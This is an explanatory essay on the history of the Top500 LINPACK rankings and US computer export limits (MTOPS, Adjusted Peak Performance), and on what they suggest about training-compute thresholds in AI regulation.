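# What the history of supercomputer rankings suggests about training-compute thresholds in AI law

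## The LINPACK test, the Top500 list and the idea of a compute threshold

The Top500 lists the 500 fastest supercomputers for which somebody has submitted a test result. It has come out every June and November since 1993, and it ranks the machines only by their speed on the LINPACK test, a program that solves a very large system of linear equations.

Compute thresholds are newer and also rely on a single number. Lawmakers choose an amount of arithmetic, and a company that uses more than this to train an AI model takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting to a regulator. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold at 10^25 operations. Long before any AI law existed, export officials similarly limited foreign sales of computers by speed.

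The Top500 and compute thresholds both rely on a proxy, a quantity that people can measure and that tends to move with the one they care about. They use LINPACK speed and training compute because nobody can measure a computer's general usefulness to science or the danger of a model that does not exist yet. The Top500's proxy has been public for 33 years, long enough to show how such a measure is affected by changes in hardware and by competition over it.

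### Operations, speeds and precision

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. "Floating-point" means that the computer stores each number as a fixed count of digits and a record of where the point goes, much as in scientific notation. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a computer performs these operations. The prefixes rise in steps of a thousand, from mega (10^6) through giga, tera and peta to exa (10^18), so a machine running at one exaFLOP/s for ten seconds performs 10^19 FLOP. The Top500 ranks computers by their speed in FLOP/s. Compute thresholds are based on the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whether a fast machine performs them in a week or a slow one in a year.

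A FLOP total is also hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the numbers used. Scientific computing usually uses double precision, which is 64 bits or about 16 significant digits per number, because rounding errors can build up over billions of steps. AI training needs much less, often 16 bits or about three digits, and most hardware works faster on shorter numbers. LineShine, the machine in Shenzhen that has led the Top500 since June 2026, has a theoretical speed of 2.7 exaFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, 5.4 on 32-bit numbers and 11 on 16-bit numbers, according to Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*. The Top500 counts only additions and multiplications of 64-bit numbers, according to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

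The list gives two speeds for each machine. Rpeak is the theoretical maximum, calculated by multiplying the number of processor cores by the clock rate and by the number of FLOP a core can finish in one tick. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 billion ticks a second, so its listed Rpeak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s implies 128 FLOP per core per tick. Rmax is the speed the machine actually reached on the LINPACK test. LineShine reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s, or 80% of its Rpeak. The gap can be much wider. *The LINPACK Benchmark* (Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet, 2002) gives the example of a 750-megahertz Pentium III that had a theoretical peak of 750 megaFLOP/s and reached 138 on the smallest version of the test.

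The list ranks by Rmax, which currently puts LineShine first. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, would be first if the list ranked by Rpeak, the theoretical speed. Its Rpeak of 2.821 exaFLOP/s is higher than LineShine's, but its Rmax of 1.809 exaFLOP/s is lower.

### From an appendix to a ranking

LINPACK was originally a package of Fortran routines for linear algebra. Jack Dongarra, Cleve Moler, Pete Stewart and James Bunch developed it over three summers at Argonne National Laboratory in the 1970s. During development they asked two dozen universities and laboratories to test the routines on their own computers and time how long two of the routines took to solve 100 equations in 100 unknowns. Moler recalls in MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark* that a problem of this size strained the campus machines of 1977, and almost half of them needed a second or more.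 The DEC-10 at Yale did not have enough memory, so the team timed 75 equations on it and extrapolated.

The LINPACK user guide of 1979 included an appendix of timings for 23 computers, and Dongarra calculated the speeds and wrote them in by hand. The timings were meant to help readers estimate how long their own problems would take, not to rank computers. The work grows with the cube of the number of equations, so a reader with 500 equations could multiply the time for 100 by 125 to get a rough figure. Dongarra and colleagues later called the benchmark "in some sense, an accident".

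Even at this stage, the LINPACK figure reflected more than hardware. Moler puts the Cray-1, then the fastest computer in the world, at 14 megaFLOP/s in 1977. TOP500's table of record holders lists a Cray-1 at 3.4 megaFLOP/s in 1979 and 12 in 1983, with the same clock rate in both years. The rules for the 100-equation test forbid any change to the program, even to its comments, so only the compiler (the software that translates a program for a particular machine) can improve. Better compilers probably account for most of the rise between 1979 and 1983. Moler's higher figure for 1977 is harder to explain.

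Dongarra maintained the table more or less as a hobby. He told Asian Scientist's *The View From The TOP500* (2018) that he added to it whenever somebody came to Argonne to sell a computer. By 2002 it covered more than 1,300 systems, and the test had three versions: the original 100 equations with the program unmodified, 1,000 equations with any program the maker liked, and a version for parallel machines that allowed any number of equations. The Top500 uses the third version.

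From 1986, Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim in Germany opened a yearly supercomputer seminar with counts of the machines in use, by manufacturer and location. These counts were good enough while "supercomputer" meant a vector computer, one that applies a single instruction to a whole row of numbers, from a handful of firms such as Cray, Fujitsu and NEC. By the end of the decade, manufacturers were also selling smaller, cheaper vector machines and massively parallel machines that joined hundreds or thousands of simpler processors, so a count that gave every machine the same weight no longer meant much.

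Meuer and his colleague Erich Strohmaier tried other measures for two years, according to *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015). They settled on a fixed-length list that ranked machines by actual performance, and chose 500 places because earlier studies suggested they could find at least that many qualifying systems. Dongarra told Sieslack, in *Jack Dongarra on TOP500*, that Meuer persuaded him to join in early 1993 and to bring the LINPACK test with him. A trial version was ready in May and the first list followed in June. Asian Scientist gives a slightly different account, in which Meuer ranked machines by peak speed and proposed a merger in 1992, while the Top500's own pages describe counts by manufacturer. The first two lists took some of their data from lists that other people kept. Since then the project has relied on submissions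 from sites and vendors.

### What the founders wanted from the number

The founders of the Top500 chose LINPACK because it had by far the most published results. The NAS Parallel Benchmarks, a rival set of tests, were closer to real scientific programs, but none of them had enough results to rank more than 40% of the machines. Strohmaier (2021), in *TOP500 and Accidental Benchmarking*, estimated that LINPACK led in coverage by at least a factor of two or three, and thought it still did.

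The Top500's compilers insisted on measured speed because manufacturers were quoting performance estimates for systems that, in the words of Strohmaier and colleagues, "did not reliably function or even exist". Experts have often urged the project to rank by theoretical peak performance instead. The project responds on its *About* page that many new systems were too unstable to run LINPACK at all, so a completed run is also a first test of reliability.

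The test also needed few rules. The problem size can be adjusted to fit the machine, and a machine reaches its highest speed on a problem that fills its memory, so a site that wants a good result has to use the whole computer even without a rule requiring it. The founders avoided tests that split into independent pieces, because a loose collection of ordinary computers could do very well on those and still be unfit for most scientific work. Such collections rank lower on LINPACK because the test requires processors to keep exchanging data.

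Strohmaier and colleagues write that LINPACK was meant to provide reproducible and comparable figures, not to stand in for applications. The Top500's pages also state that no single number can reflect a system's overall performance. They advise computing centres not to choose a machine by its rank, and criticise politicians' tendency to treat the rank as valid for every use.

The founders also needed to define a supercomputer. Strohmaier and Meuer (2003), in *Supercomputing*, explain that the definition had to be independent of architecture and had to change as computers got faster. The founders therefore defined supercomputers as the 500 most powerful systems at any given time, without specifying a speed. In June 1993 a machine needed 422 megaFLOP/s for the last place on the list. By June 2021 it needed 1.52 petaFLOP/s, about 3.6 million times as much. If the founders had used the 1993 figure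 as a fixed definition, ordinary personal computers would soon have met it. The 2002 paper by Dongarra and colleagues lists a Pentium 4 processor at 1,190 megaFLOP/s on the 100-equation test.

A relative cutoff of this kind needs no committee to update it, but it moves only as fast as people buy machines. Until about 2012, an average list had about 190 new systems out of 500. The November 2026 list had just 27, the lowest number on record (TOP500, 2026), although the speed needed for the lower ranks still rose. A compute threshold in a law is absolute, so it stays the same until someone with the authority to change it does so.

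### How an HPL run works

HPL, the current form of the test, is a free program that solves a random dense system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic (Petitet, Whaley and colleagues, 2018, *HPL*). Sites may write their own version, but many use HPL with the chip maker's tuned routines for multiplying matrices.

The site running the test picks N, the number of equations, and the program fills an N-by-N matrix A and a column b with random numbers. The matrix is "dense", meaning that practically every entry is nonzero, whereas most large matrices in engineering are nearly all zeros. The program must find the N unknowns x for which Ax = b. It divides the matrix into blocks and assigns them to the processors in rotation, so that every processor has work until late in the run. Timing starts once the blocks have been distributed.

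The main stage is LU factorisation, a systematic version of the elimination method taught at school. The program uses the first equation to remove the first unknown from all the others, the second to remove the second unknown from those below it, and so on until the last equation has a single unknown left. Before each step it finds the largest remaining entry in the column and swaps that row to the top, which limits rounding errors (partial pivoting). To save time, HPL works through the matrix in panels of many columns. It factors one panel and sends the result to the other processors, which update the rest of the matrix by multiplying blocks together. These multiplications account for nearly all the arithmetic. The program then solves the resulting triangular system from the last equation upwards, using the unknowns already found to calculate the next, and the timing ends when this is done.

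The program then checks the solution's accuracy. It regenerates the original matrix and computes how far Ax is from b, scaled by the size of the matrix, the size of the solution and the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. The scaled error must be of the order of one. This check prevents a site from gaining speed through careless arithmetic, and Moler notes that a large error has more than once exposed a fault in the hardware or the system.

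The program then works out the speed by dividing a number of operations by the time taken. It does not count the operations. It credits every run with the same formula,

(2/3)N^3 + 2N^2 FLOP,

and for large N only the first term matters. The formula comes from the elimination itself. When m equations remain, removing one unknown from them takes about m^2 multiplications and m^2 subtractions, and the sum of 2m^2 over all values of m from N down to 1 is close to (2/3)N^3. Two machines that solve a problem of the same size get the same credit, whatever their programs did on the way.

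Sites can choose N, the number of equations, because machines score higher on larger problems and the higher score is a fair one. Doubling N multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four, so the processors spend more time calculating and less time waiting for data. Dongarra and colleagues ran HPL with matrices of different sizes on 64 processors of a Compaq cluster at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The cluster reached 26 gigaFLOP/s with 5,000 equations and 67.5 gigaFLOP/s with 53,000. The Top500 advises sites to choose N so that the matrix takes up about 80% of the memory.

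Because LINPACK credits every solution of a given size with the same number of operations, a site could raise its score by using a method that needs fewer. Volker Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices is one example. The ordinary method, when it cuts each of two matrices into four blocks, takes eight smaller multiplications. Strassen's takes seven and some extra additions, and the saving repeats each time the blocks are cut up again. One level of it could raise the reported speed by up to a seventh on the same hardware, enough to lift a machine actually running at 90% of its theoretical peak past 100%. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* page therefore requires LU factorisation with partial pivoting and an operation count of (2/3)N^3 in double precision, and it excludes Strassen's method by name. It also excludes solving in low precision and then refining the answer, and imitating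 floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic.

Strohmaier and colleagues point out that the Top500 list cannot be used to study progress in algorithms, because it deliberately keeps the algorithm fixed. The founders accept this limitation. The list can fix the algorithm because participation is voluntary and everyone solves the same kind of problem. Regulators, by contrast, can hardly forbid developers from finding training methods that produce the same ability with fewer operations.

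In its call for entries to the 2026 lists, TOP500 says it checks a random sample of systems by contacting the sites directly. It also says it will disqualify any computer whose major purpose is a high ranking.

### The LineShine run as a calculation

The June 2026 list, which Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) edited, has everything one needs to reconstruct LineShine's run. (This Meuer is Martin. Hans Meuer died in 2014.) The problem had N = 37,647,359 equations. A matrix of that size has 1.4 x 10^15 entries, and at eight bytes each they fill 11.3 petabytes, most of the roughly 13 petabytes of memory that Dongarra reports for the whole machine. The credit and the time follow:

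(2/3) x 37,647,359^3 ≈ 3.6 x 10^22 FLOP

3.6 x 10^22 FLOP ÷ 2.198 x 10^18 FLOP/s ≈ 16,200 seconds, or 4.5 hours

At the listed power of 42 megawatts, the run used about 190 megawatt-hours of electricity. El Capitan's run was much shorter. Its operators chose N = 24,768,000, for which the test credits about 10^22 FLOP, and that takes 93 minutes at 1.809 exaFLOP/s. The ranking compares rates, so the difference in total work does not affect it.

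At its LINPACK speed, LineShine would take 4.5 million seconds, or about 53 days, to perform 10^25 FLOP, one of the compute thresholds in AI law. That is about 280 times as long as the run described above.

But the 53-day figure is based on a benchmark speed, not a training speed, so it doesn't predict how long LineShine would need to train such a model. Dongarra also gives the machine's results on two companion tests. HPCG stresses memory and communication, and HPL-MxP solves the LINPACK problem mostly in low precision before restoring full accuracy. The estimated time for 10^25 FLOP depends greatly on which result is used as the machine's speed.

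| Test on LineShine | Speed (exaFLOP/s) | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| HPCG | 0.022 | about 14 years |
| HPL, the Top500's test | 2.198 | 53 days |
| HPL-MxP | 7.92 | 15 days |

Training an AI model is closer to the bottom row than to the top one, since it consists largely of low-precision matrix multiplication. It still differs from all three tests. A training run lasts for weeks and loses time to moving data between chips, saving its progress and restarting after failures. How much time it loses depends on the model and the skill of the people running it. Experts in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) say that first place on the list is a poor guide to a country's position in AI.

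### Proxies under pressure

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy because developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas they can't test what a model can do until it exists. Larger training runs have also, on the whole, produced more capable models. But relying on this link can weaken it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them as instruments of control. In its common form, the law says that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it.

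The Top500 seems a textbook case of a benchmark becoming a worse design target over time. Dongarra told Sieslack that in the early 1990s, designing for a better LINPACK result also made real scientific programs run faster. Some two decades later, he thought designing for LINPACK could lead to choices that were wrong for the machine's intended work.

Goodhart's law explains only part of this, however. Moler points out that floating-point multiplication was relatively slow in the 1970s, so LINPACK times tracked the times of more complicated programs. Today a typical program spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory, which LINPACK hardly tests. That correlation would have weakened even if nobody had cared about the ranking. Rules against gaming do not fix an outdated proxy, and a new proxy does not stay reliable for long if people have strong reasons to game it.

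It is debatable how much the link has weakened. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the top machine of each year from 1993 to 2014 with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for outstanding scientific programs on supercomputers. The winning programs ran on average at half the LINPACK speed of the top machine, and the two series grew at nearly the same pace, by factors of 1.85 and 1.89 a year. They also report a correlation of 0.99, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because any two quantities that grow exponentially for twenty years will correlate closely. The yearly ratios are more informative, and they range from 14% in 2003 to 160% in 2001, when the winner used a special-purpose computer that was not on the list. LINPACK has therefore tracked the long-term trend well, but it is a much less reliable guide to any single machine.

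A site on the Top500 benefits from reporting higher performance, so the list's editors have to watch for inflated claims and for machines that exist mainly to score well on the test. A developer near a legal compute threshold instead benefits from reporting less compute, so a regulator has to look for unreported computing operations.

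## Legal speed limits on exported computers, 1993 to 2006

In the 1990s the US government used a formula to rate computers' speed, and American makers needed an export licence to sell machines above a certain rating to countries such as China and Russia. A licence took time and the government could refuse it, so a rating just under the limit was worth money to a maker with foreign customers. An AI developer near a training-compute threshold now has the same interest in a low figure.

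Officials had to keep raising the limit as computers got faster. These changes are unusually well documented because a 1997 law made the President justify each increase to Congress, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the justifications. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise in the limit.

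### MTOPS, a rating worked out on paper

The limits were set in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. The Commerce Department, which licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, applied this unit to computers from 1991 until April 2006. Exporters calculated a machine's rating from the manufacturer's own timings, without having to run it. Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), reprinted the formula in the same rule that replaced MTOPS for computers.

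The exporter first found the rate R at which each computing element, roughly each arithmetic unit, could perform operations. The next step adjusted R for the length of the numbers by multiplying it by

L = 1/3 + (word length in bits)/96,

which is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. Short numbers counted for less, but they did count. Finally the exporter added up the elements, with the fastest at full value and the rest at a discount, since processors that work together lose time exchanging data. Where the elements shared one memory, each further element counted at 0.75 of its rating. Where they had separate memories and fast links, the weight was 0.75 up to the 32nd element, then 0.60, then 0.45, and 0.30 for every element after the 256th. A machine with 1,024 such elements of 1,000 MTOPS each therefore rated

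1,000 x (1 + 31 x 0.75 + 32 x 0.60 + 192 x 0.45 + 768 x 0.30) ≈ 360,000 MTOPS,

or about 35% of the plain sum.

Exporters counted elements together in one rating only if they shared memory or if specially designed hardware joined them. Computers that a customer connected through an ordinary network kept separate ratings. This exclusion later weakened the limit more than any error in the weights did.

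Export officials, unlike the Top500's founders, preferred a theoretical figure to a measured one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a rating for export control has to be easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single number. A LINPACK result depends on the software as well as the machine, so two exporters could get different figures for the same product.

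### The country tiers of 1996

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, using criteria such as their weapons programmes, export controls and relations with the United States. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence at any speed. Tier 2 covered 106 countries, including South Korea and most of Latin America, with a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. The government allowed almost no computer exports to the seven countries in tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

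Most of the argument concerned tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Civilian buyers there could buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but the limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and those connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The general limit before 1996 had been 1,500 MTOPS.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) rates a PC with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip at 408 MTOPS, so the military limit of 2,000 MTOPS was only about five times the rating of a desktop computer. A select committee of the House of Representatives nevertheless judged, in *High Performance Computers*, that China was already using fast computers in its nuclear weapons work, and that machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more could help design warheads, although a designer could manage without them.

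Later changes raised the tier 3 limit quickly. The table gives the main steps and the reason that officials offered for each figure.

| Date | Limit for tier 3 countries | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (civilian), 2,000 (military) | Machines expected to be on general sale by 1997 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | An eight-processor computer expected in early 2001 |
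| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Linked computers expected by the end of 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 32-processor servers expected in early 2002 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS, a new unit | Chinese linked computers on the Top500, and the US government's own needs |

If the limit rose nearly a thousandfold to 190,000 MTOPS, it was about 200 MTOPS in 1993. At its average rate of growth, the fastest machine on the Top500 became roughly 150 times faster in eight years, so this progress explains only part of the increase. Officials also chose to control less, and they tied the limit to mass-market processors, whose ratings rose even faster, from about 400 MTOPS for the Pentium II to between 3,000 and 4,000 for the fastest such chip in August 2000.

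### The Stanford study and the fall in licences

The 1996 limits relied on a study that Seymour Goodman and two colleagues at Stanford University wrote for the Commerce and Defense Departments. They concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already on sale worldwide and uncontrollable, and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. They considered machines uncontrollable if tracking them would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. They judged this from six factors, including a computer's size, the number sold and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. They also argued that a seller loses track of a model about two years after its launch, when the first owners replace their machines and pass the old ones on.

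GAO's auditors thought the reasoning plausible in places but found no data behind it. The Stanford team had not estimated the cost of tracking, and its thresholds were vague, with the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranging from 200 to several thousand. The team had not assessed what countries such as China could do with faster computers, though Commerce and Defense had asked it to. Goodman told the auditors that the US government did not collect such information systematically. Officials also could not explain the figure of 2,000 for military buyers, which was well below the level that their own study called uncontrollable.

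The Defense Department replied that the Stanford study was only one of many sources for the decision. GAO then reviewed the four sources that officials had named and reported that the Stanford study was the only one they consistently cited. The Commerce Department called the old policy "a relic of the Cold War" and said that GAO had asked the wrong question. GAO had looked for foreign firms that could replace American suppliers and had found few. Three were Japanese companies, two of which reported no sales to tier 3, and one was a German company that had made several sales there. Commerce thought this test made little sense in a global market where American machines circulated widely.

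Commerce had a point that machines were hard to track. But the argument was also self-reinforcing, since the more machines American firms sold without a licence, the harder that class of machine became to control.

The number of export licences Commerce approved for such computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Over the same period, exports of the machines it counted rose from 301 to 3,330, although the minimum speed counted also rose, from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS. GAO warned that the rule change might not fully explain these shifts, and the market was growing. Between January 1996 and September 1997, 77 of the machines went to China, all without individual licences.

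The two limits for tier 3 required exporters to decide whether a customer was civilian or military, and in China they often lacked the information to do so. Whether a machine between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS needed a licence depended on this judgement and could not be settled by measuring the machine. In one case, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

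### The reasons Congress asked for

Congress responded in November 1997 with rules in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify Commerce before they sold any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and the government had ten days to object. Commerce had to check on every such machine after delivery. Whenever the President wanted to raise the limit, he had to send Congress a report on how widely other countries already offered machines between the old limit and the new, all the military uses such machines could have, and the effect of those uses on national security.

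The notification rule caught some sales that the licence limit would have allowed. *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (Westin, 2001), GAO testimony to a Senate committee, reports that exporters filed 3,764 complete notifications between February 1998 and September 2000. Commerce asked for a full licence application in 204 cases, and 165 of those ended without a licence. It refused 12 and returned the rest, some over concerns about the buyer and some because information was missing. Westin called the lower notification level a "tripwire". Officials effectively abolished it in January 2001 by setting both the notification level and the licence limit at 85,000 MTOPS.

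The reports to Congress were much weaker. When the limit rose to 28,000 in August 2000, the President's report covered 22 military uses, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the study it relied on listed 172 at or below that speed. Defense officials said they lacked the resources for their own review and had picked three of the study's ten categories. The new limit of 85,000 in January 2001 covered all but four of the 194 uses then on the list, but the report on that increase did not mention this. None of the reports assessed what particular countries might gain.

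The reports did discuss the market. Officials set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. Two years later, Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 MTOPS limit depended on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on the military programs that such machines could run.

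By then, MTOPS no longer worked as a proxy for military danger. Defense Department data showed that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the department's computing needs. GAO took this as a reason to study the risk before raising the limit. The State Department instead concluded that the limit protected very little, because nearly all military work ran on machines below any limit that officials could enforce.

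### Linked computers

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers networked to share one task. In May 1999 Commerce's technical advisory committee reported that people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached up to about 70,000 MTOPS, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed the figure in February 2000. The new limit of 28,000 MTOPS that August was well under half of what a buyer could assemble from parts that needed no licence. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective, and the Livermore analysts wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

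Linking computers into a cluster added only 10 to 30% to their cost. Clusters were less capable than their total rating implied, and the Livermore analysts estimated that they reached at most about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel machines. Experts at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, thought clusters were easier to build than to run, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. This was less of an obstacle in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. An Indian facility already on Commerce's list of suspect buyers was advertising its own cluster design.

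MTOPS could not deal with this, and it was also failing on single machines. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not reflect how fast data moved between processor and memory. At a meeting in December 1997, officials, academics and manufacturers found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, though they still considered the unit usable for a single computing element. By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that it was outdated and needed replacing.

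They could not agree on what should replace it. GAO collected 12 ideas, and several of them bear on the comparison with the Top500:

- Counting processors would have been simple, but experts had no agreed definition of a processor.
- A limit in terms of LINPACK speed would have used an accepted industry test. Commerce's advisers pointed out that a change of operating system changes the result. Some industry representatives added that designers could get round the purpose of any benchmark once the government had fixed on it.
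- A limit tied to the Top500 itself would have required a licence for any computer fast enough for the list, or for its top 250 or 100. Supporters liked its public test, and the fact that one or two new chips could not suddenly upset it.
- Sandia National Laboratories proposed tying the limit to the chips already in mass production, with a review every six months.

The last two proposals would have replaced the fixed number with one that moves with the market, as the Top500's definition of a supercomputer does. The objection to the Sandia plan, that sales figures reflect commerce rather than security, was fair, but officials were by then already using sales forecasts to set the fixed number.

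Officials also had a legal reason to keep MTOPS. The 1997 law named the unit, so Commerce maintained that only Congress could replace it. In December 2001 the United States opposed a European Union proposal to drop the unit from international controls, partly for this reason. In January 2001 President Clinton had proposed ending controls on computer hardware for all but seven countries and relying on software controls, which nobody had yet developed. Congress was not persuaded, and in May 2003 the House rejected a repeal of the 1997 rules by 217 votes to 207. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing by Congress's research service, records this vote and notes that most new desktop computers in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, selling any of these to a Chinese military buyer would have required a license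 from Commerce, as would selling many of them to a Chinese school.

### The servers that one firm made

The limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 because of a forecast about servers that hardly existed at the time. In August 2001 an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, asked in a letter for a higher limit. Its representatives told Defense officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers early in 2002. The President's report to Congress repeated the forecast and named ten manufacturers.

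GAO's staff contacted all ten. As of May 2002, only Unisys was making such a server. Some of the others planned one for 2003 or later, and some had no plans, for lack of software and customers. A market research firm had no record of shipments in the first quarter of 2002. Commerce could have run a formal study of foreign supply, but officials said that industry had made its case informally and that the department lacked the resources. One of the coalition's two chairmen was Unisys's director of government affairs. The number came from people the limit applied to, and nobody in government checked it before it became the rule. This is not evidence of bad faith, and forecasts of new hardware are often early.

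In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved all but one. Six of the approved machines were for China. Checks after delivery were a larger problem, with more than 700 outstanding in China, where the government decided when American officials could visit.

The Commerce Department rejected GAO's findings and said it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. It also quoted GAO's 2000 report and argued that if clusters had made the system ineffective, GAO could hardly insist on a low limit for single machines. GAO replied that clusters were slower and took more effort, and that a higher limit let the same buyer avoid these drawbacks by ordering a finished machine. The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps but held that fast computers "can no longer be controlled effectively" and that clusters could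 do the same work in the vast majority of cases, including weapons design, though sometimes a little more slowly. The Defense Department did not address the findings and said it was already reviewing the controls.

The Defense Department had taken a position that contradicted the State Department's. Its October 2001 analysis concluded that clusters did not match the overall performance of finished machines and did not justify removing controls on every class of fast computer. But Defense officials disagreed among themselves about clusters. Those responsible for science and for technology security policy thought that foreign buyers could already build clusters beyond 190,000 MTOPS, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought that serious obstacles remained.

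Each side was right about some programs. A cluster was nearly as good as a single machine of the same total speed for programs that split into pieces needing little contact with one another. But several experts told GAO that programs needing constant data exchange or an immediate answer, as on a battlefield, might not run well on clusters. MTOPS ratings could not reflect this difference. To remain useful, a limit would have to apply to the machines that best ran the second kind of program.

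The rise to 190,000 also put the US level above the 28,000 still used by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinated export controls. Other members complained that the United States had acted alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2003) reported that the group agreed in December 2002 to raise its level to 190,000 as well.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The United States and Japan proposed the replacement for MTOPS, the Wassenaar members accepted it unanimously, and it came into force in April 2006. In 2002 the State Department had told GAO that its partners would never accept a limit in "adjusted Gflops", an earlier, similar idea.

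Adjusted Peak Performance, or APP, counts only additions and multiplications of numbers with at least 64 bits. The exporter multiplies each processor's clock rate by the number of such operations it can finish per tick, which gives a peak speed R, and then applies a weight W for the type of processor:

APP = W1 x R1 + W2 x R2 + ... + Wn x Rn

W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other processor. The result is in weighted teraFLOPS, and the limit in the 2006 rule was 0.75.

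A machine with vector processors and a peak speed of 1 TFLOP/s scored 0.9 x 1 = 0.9, which was over the limit, while a machine with ordinary processors and the same peak speed scored 0.3 x 1 = 0.3, well under it. A vector machine reached the limit at 0.83 TFLOP/s and an ordinary one at 2.5 TFLOP/s, three times the speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the weights after comparing performance on LINPACK and on programs of interest to the government, and described 0.3 as a rough approximation. In effect, the law included an estimate of the average fraction of peak speed that each design delivered on useful work.

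The rule on networks mattered more. As under MTOPS, exporters added processors together only if they shared a memory or if specially designed hardware connected them. Two example systems in the bureau's guide to the formula, both using AMD's Opteron processors at the same clock rate, show how much this mattered.

| Machine | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | APP | Over the 0.75 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector machine | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
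| Machine with ordinary processors | 1 | 0.3 | No |
| Cray XT3, 1,024 Opterons on Cray's own network | 5.3 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 256 four-processor Opteron servers on Ethernet | 5.3 | 0.006 | No |

The last two have the same number of processors and the same peak speed, but their scores differ by a factor of 256. The cluster's score is that of a single server, however many servers the owner adds. The bureau knew this and had decided that nobody could control clusters, so the rule should cover only the specialised machines that a foreign buyer could not easily build. In setting the level at 0.75, it treated the Chinese clusters then on the Top500 as evidence of what China could already do. It also wanted to keep control of the kind of machine that the Defense and Energy Departments used.

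APP was a better measure for its purpose, but the new limit covered far fewer computers. Every computer that could be exported without a licence under the 190,000 MTOPS limit was also below the new limit of 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS, and some that had needed a licence no longer did. The bureau expected licence applications to fall by about 90%, or six applications in six months. Exporters had filed 459 applications in fiscal year 1995.

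The change of unit also exposed an older oversight. A provision of the regulations exempted computers under 500 MTOPS from a duty to notify Congress about certain sales to countries that supported terrorism. Some computers could qualify while national security controls began at 260 MTOPS, but none could after that threshold rose to 2,000 in 1998. Officials then raised the main limit several more times without noticing the obsolete exemption, and removed it only in 2006.

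The bureau complained that MTOPS counted arithmetic on short numbers, which the multimedia features of cheap processors could do very quickly, and so overstated those processors' scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. The new formula, APP, therefore excludes short numbers, and a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero. This suited the science of the time, but AI training relies mostly on short numbers, so the limits on AI chips that began in 2022 needed a different measure.

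## National prestige and machines designed for the ranking, 2002 to 2014

In the spring of 2002, a Japanese government computer called the Earth Simulator ran the LINPACK test at 35.86 teraFLOP/s, compared with 7.2 for the previous leader, ASCI White at Lawrence Livermore. It took first place on the June 2002 list and held it for five lists in a row. According to TOP500, no other new leader has beaten its predecessor by such a large margin.

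Japan had built the machine to run climate models, not to top the ranking. The government decided to fund it in 1997, largely in response to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, GridToday (2002) reported. Its designers measured how an existing climate model performed on different hardware, and Dongarra (2002) reproduced their figures in *It's a Sign, Not a Race*, a talk to advisers of the US Department of Energy. The model ran at 1 to 7% of theoretical peak speed on parallel machines made from ordinary microprocessors, and at about 30% on those made from vector processors. NEC therefore built the Earth Simulator from 5,120 vector processors, at a cost of at least $350 million.

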